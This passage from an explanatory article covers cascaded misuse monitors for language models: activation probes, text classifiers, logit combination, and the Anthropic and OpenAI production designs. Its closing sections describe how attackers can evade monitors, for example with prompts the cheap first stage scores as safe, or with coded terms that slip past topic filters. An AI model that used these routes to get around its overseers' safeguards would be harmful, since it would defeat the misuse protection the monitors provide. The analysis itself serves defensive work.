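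How well escalating around the median works also depends on how common high-stakes conversations are. They make up half of the study's test sets, so the median score is roughly the boundary between high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. If 1% of real traffic were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary low-stakes conversations, and nearly all the conversations sent to the text monitor would be of that kind. A provider using this rule should instead centre the band on the score at which it flags conversations. If it expects to flag about 1% of traffic, that score would be near the 99th percentile, and the rule would select many of the same conversations as Anthropic's.

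McKenzie and colleagues also tried escalating the cases with the highest or lowest probe scores, and replacing the probe's score with the text monitor's. Escalating cases near the median and averaging the two scores worked most consistently, though the balanced test sets may have favoured that choice.

Staging saved less compute in this study than it did at Anthropic. Running a finetuned Llama 8B on only the 40% of cases where the probe's scores were least certain gave the same mean AUROC as running it on every case. When a text monitor outperformed the probe, a cascade of the two typically matched the monitor's accuracy with a third to a half of the compute. A finetuned Gemma model with 1 billion parameters did worse than the probe, but a cascade of the two did better than either alone.

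The exception was the strongest monitor, prompted Llama 70B. At a fraction of the cost, a cascade came close to its accuracy but never exceeded it. One likely reason is that averaging gives the weaker probe as much weight as the stronger judge. The probe also reads the activations of the same Llama model, so the two may make some of the same mistakes. These results give a provider no reason to add a probe if it can afford to run its best judge on everything.

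### Why a probe and a text classifier combine well

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether two monitors do better together when both read everything. They combined the monitors' logits:

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

When every combination was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe and the Haiku classifier together let the fewest attacks through, substantially fewer than either alone. Combining the Haiku classifier with the smaller text classifier helped only modestly, even though that pair takes more compute to run.

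The difference makes sense if the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. Suppose each monitor's score is the right score plus a random error with variance σ², and the errors of the two monitors have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

If ρ is 1, both monitors always make the same error and averaging achieves nothing. If ρ is 0, averaging halves the variance.

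Suppose a typical attack scores two standard deviations above the threshold, with normally distributed errors. One monitor misses 2.3% of such attacks. Averaging its scores with those of a second, equally accurate monitor lowers the miss rate only to 2.0% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, but to 1.0% if the correlation is 0.5. The second monitor is far more useful when it fails on different attacks from the first.

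The probe's relatively low correlation with the Haiku classifier supports this explanation only indirectly, because scores also correlate when both monitors are right. The drop in successful attacks is more direct evidence that the probe adds something. The researchers chose α for each pair using the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

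There is also a theoretical reason to add logits. McKenzie and colleagues point to a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues, which uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to combine monitors under a fixed budget. According to the lemma, the highest detection rate for a given false positive rate comes from flagging the conversations with the largest ratio

P(scores | harmful) / P(scores | harmless)

If the monitors' errors are independent, this ratio is the product of the monitors' individual ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. A calibrated monitor's logit equals the logarithm of its ratio plus a constant, so adding the logits gives the ideal ranking. When the errors are correlated, adding the logits counts the shared evidence twice.

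### Anthropic's production system

In the production system, the probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a finetuned Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

A low score from the text classifier therefore doesn't automatically cancel a high score from the probe. If the probe's logit is 4 and the system refuses any combined score above 0 (an illustrative threshold), the answer continues only if the classifier's logit is below −4.9. An attacker who lowers the classifier's logit only slightly will still be stopped when the probe's logit is high.

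Cunningham and colleagues ran the system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored live conversations without acting on them. Out of every million queries, the probe escalated about 55,000 and the full system flagged about 500. About one in 110 escalated queries was therefore flagged after the text classifier read it. These figures don't show how many of the 500 were harmful.

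The paper compares this 0.05% with the 0.38% of Anthropic's 2025 system. Its own rerun of the older design, at 0.073%, is probably a fairer baseline and makes the improvement much smaller. The production system flagged more traffic than the two-stage system, about 500 queries per million compared with 360. Its main advantage over the two-stage system is that it costs less to run.

A cascade can also save less computation in production than on a test set. On a set of exchanges about weapons, a cascade of the probe and the Haiku classifier missed fewer attacks than the Haiku classifier alone and used a hundredth of the computation, which would mean the probe escalated about 1% of exchanges. In production the probe escalated 5.5%, so the cascade used closer to an eighteenth of the computation.

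Anthropic has since used the same structure for cybersecurity. The security company NeuralTrust describes the safeguards on Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, as a probe that screens all traffic and escalates flagged conversations to a trained language-model classifier. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers detect cybersecurity use, the less capable Opus 4.8 takes over, according to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5. False alarms then do less harm, because a wrongly flagged programmer still gets an answer.

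The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model's classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable 5's. Some of that drop comes from a change in policy rather than better detection, since a classifier with less to forbid will trigger less often even if it makes just as many mistakes. Anthropic now lets Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code at every access level, though its safeguards still block the same work on compiled programs.

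### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

The first stage of OpenAI's cascade checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm. In September 2026, OpenAI described the version that guards GPT-6 Astra. Some of its topic classifiers read the conversation's text, and others read the model's activations. If any classifier flags the content, a reasoning judge assigns the response to a category in OpenAI's threat taxonomy, if one applies, and blocks high-risk responses.

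Filtering by topic helps against jailbreaks because a role-play or fictional frame can hide a user's intent, but a useful answer about a toxin usually still reads like chemistry. However, it also sends many harmless conversations to the expensive stage, including those of biology students and programmers. Coded language can defeat the filter too. If a user and a model call reagents "food flavorings", a topic classifier may label the conversation as cooking.

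Escalating a conversation when any classifier flags it makes such misses less likely. If a text classifier and an activation classifier each missed 5% of relevant conversations and their errors were independent, both would miss only 0.25%. If they missed the same conversations, the figure would stay at 5%. The rule also raises the cost, because the share of conversations escalated can be as high as the sum of the shares that each classifier flags.

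For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a check of the model's activations while it is writing. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. OpenAI first deployed this with GPT-5.6.

In this design, a false alarm at the first stage briefly delays the user's answer instead of blocking it. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work that doesn't appear to involve cybersecurity. Long tasks, like long answers, probably give the monitors more chances to raise a false alarm.

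OpenAI also escalates whole accounts. An account above a certain level of risk can go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person, and the monitors read more context for high-risk users. The reasoning is the same as for the cascade, since reading a long history is practical for a few accounts but not for all of them.

### What the first stage misses

A cascade in which the second stage makes the final decision can't detect more attacks than its first stage escalates. If a probe misses 5% of attacks, the system detects at most 95%, even if the text classifier behind the probe is perfect. Combining the two scores, as Anthropic does, doesn't change this limit, because the system combines them only after the probe has escalated the conversation.

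This matters more against attackers than on a test set. An attacker can get past both monitors by finding one kind of prompt that the cheaper one classifies as safe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that even a slightly weaker first stage could give an attacker a significant advantage. They add that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because the probes are built into the model being attacked.

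Cunningham and colleagues tried to limit the problem in their two-stage system by setting the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. This protects against attacks that resemble known ones. In the bounties, the two-stage system performed about as well as the exchange classifier, although the counts were too small to rule out a moderate loss from the weaker first stage.

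Providers can't easily measure these misses in real traffic. Suppose a first stage escalates 10% of a million conversations and misses 50 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Those 50 are among the 900,000 conversations it didn't escalate. Sending a random 1% of these to the second stage would add 9,000 checks and find an average of 0.5 missed cases. Checking the conversations that scored just below the threshold would probably find more, but not the attacks that received very low scores.

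Account history can also help find harmful conversations that the first stage would miss. An attacker usually fails many times before finding a prompt that works, and some of those failures will trigger the first stage. If the provider then sends everything from that account to the second stage for a while, the second stage will check the successful prompt even if the first stage gives it a low score. This doesn't help against an attacker who develops the prompt on one account and uses it on another.

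A policy change can open the same gap without any attacker. Suppose a company rewrites its judge's policy to cover cheating in an online game. If the judge only receives conversations flagged by a classifier trained to find violence and fraud, most conversations about cheating will never reach it. The company has to retrain the classifier too, or send the judge a separate stream of conversations chosen by topic.
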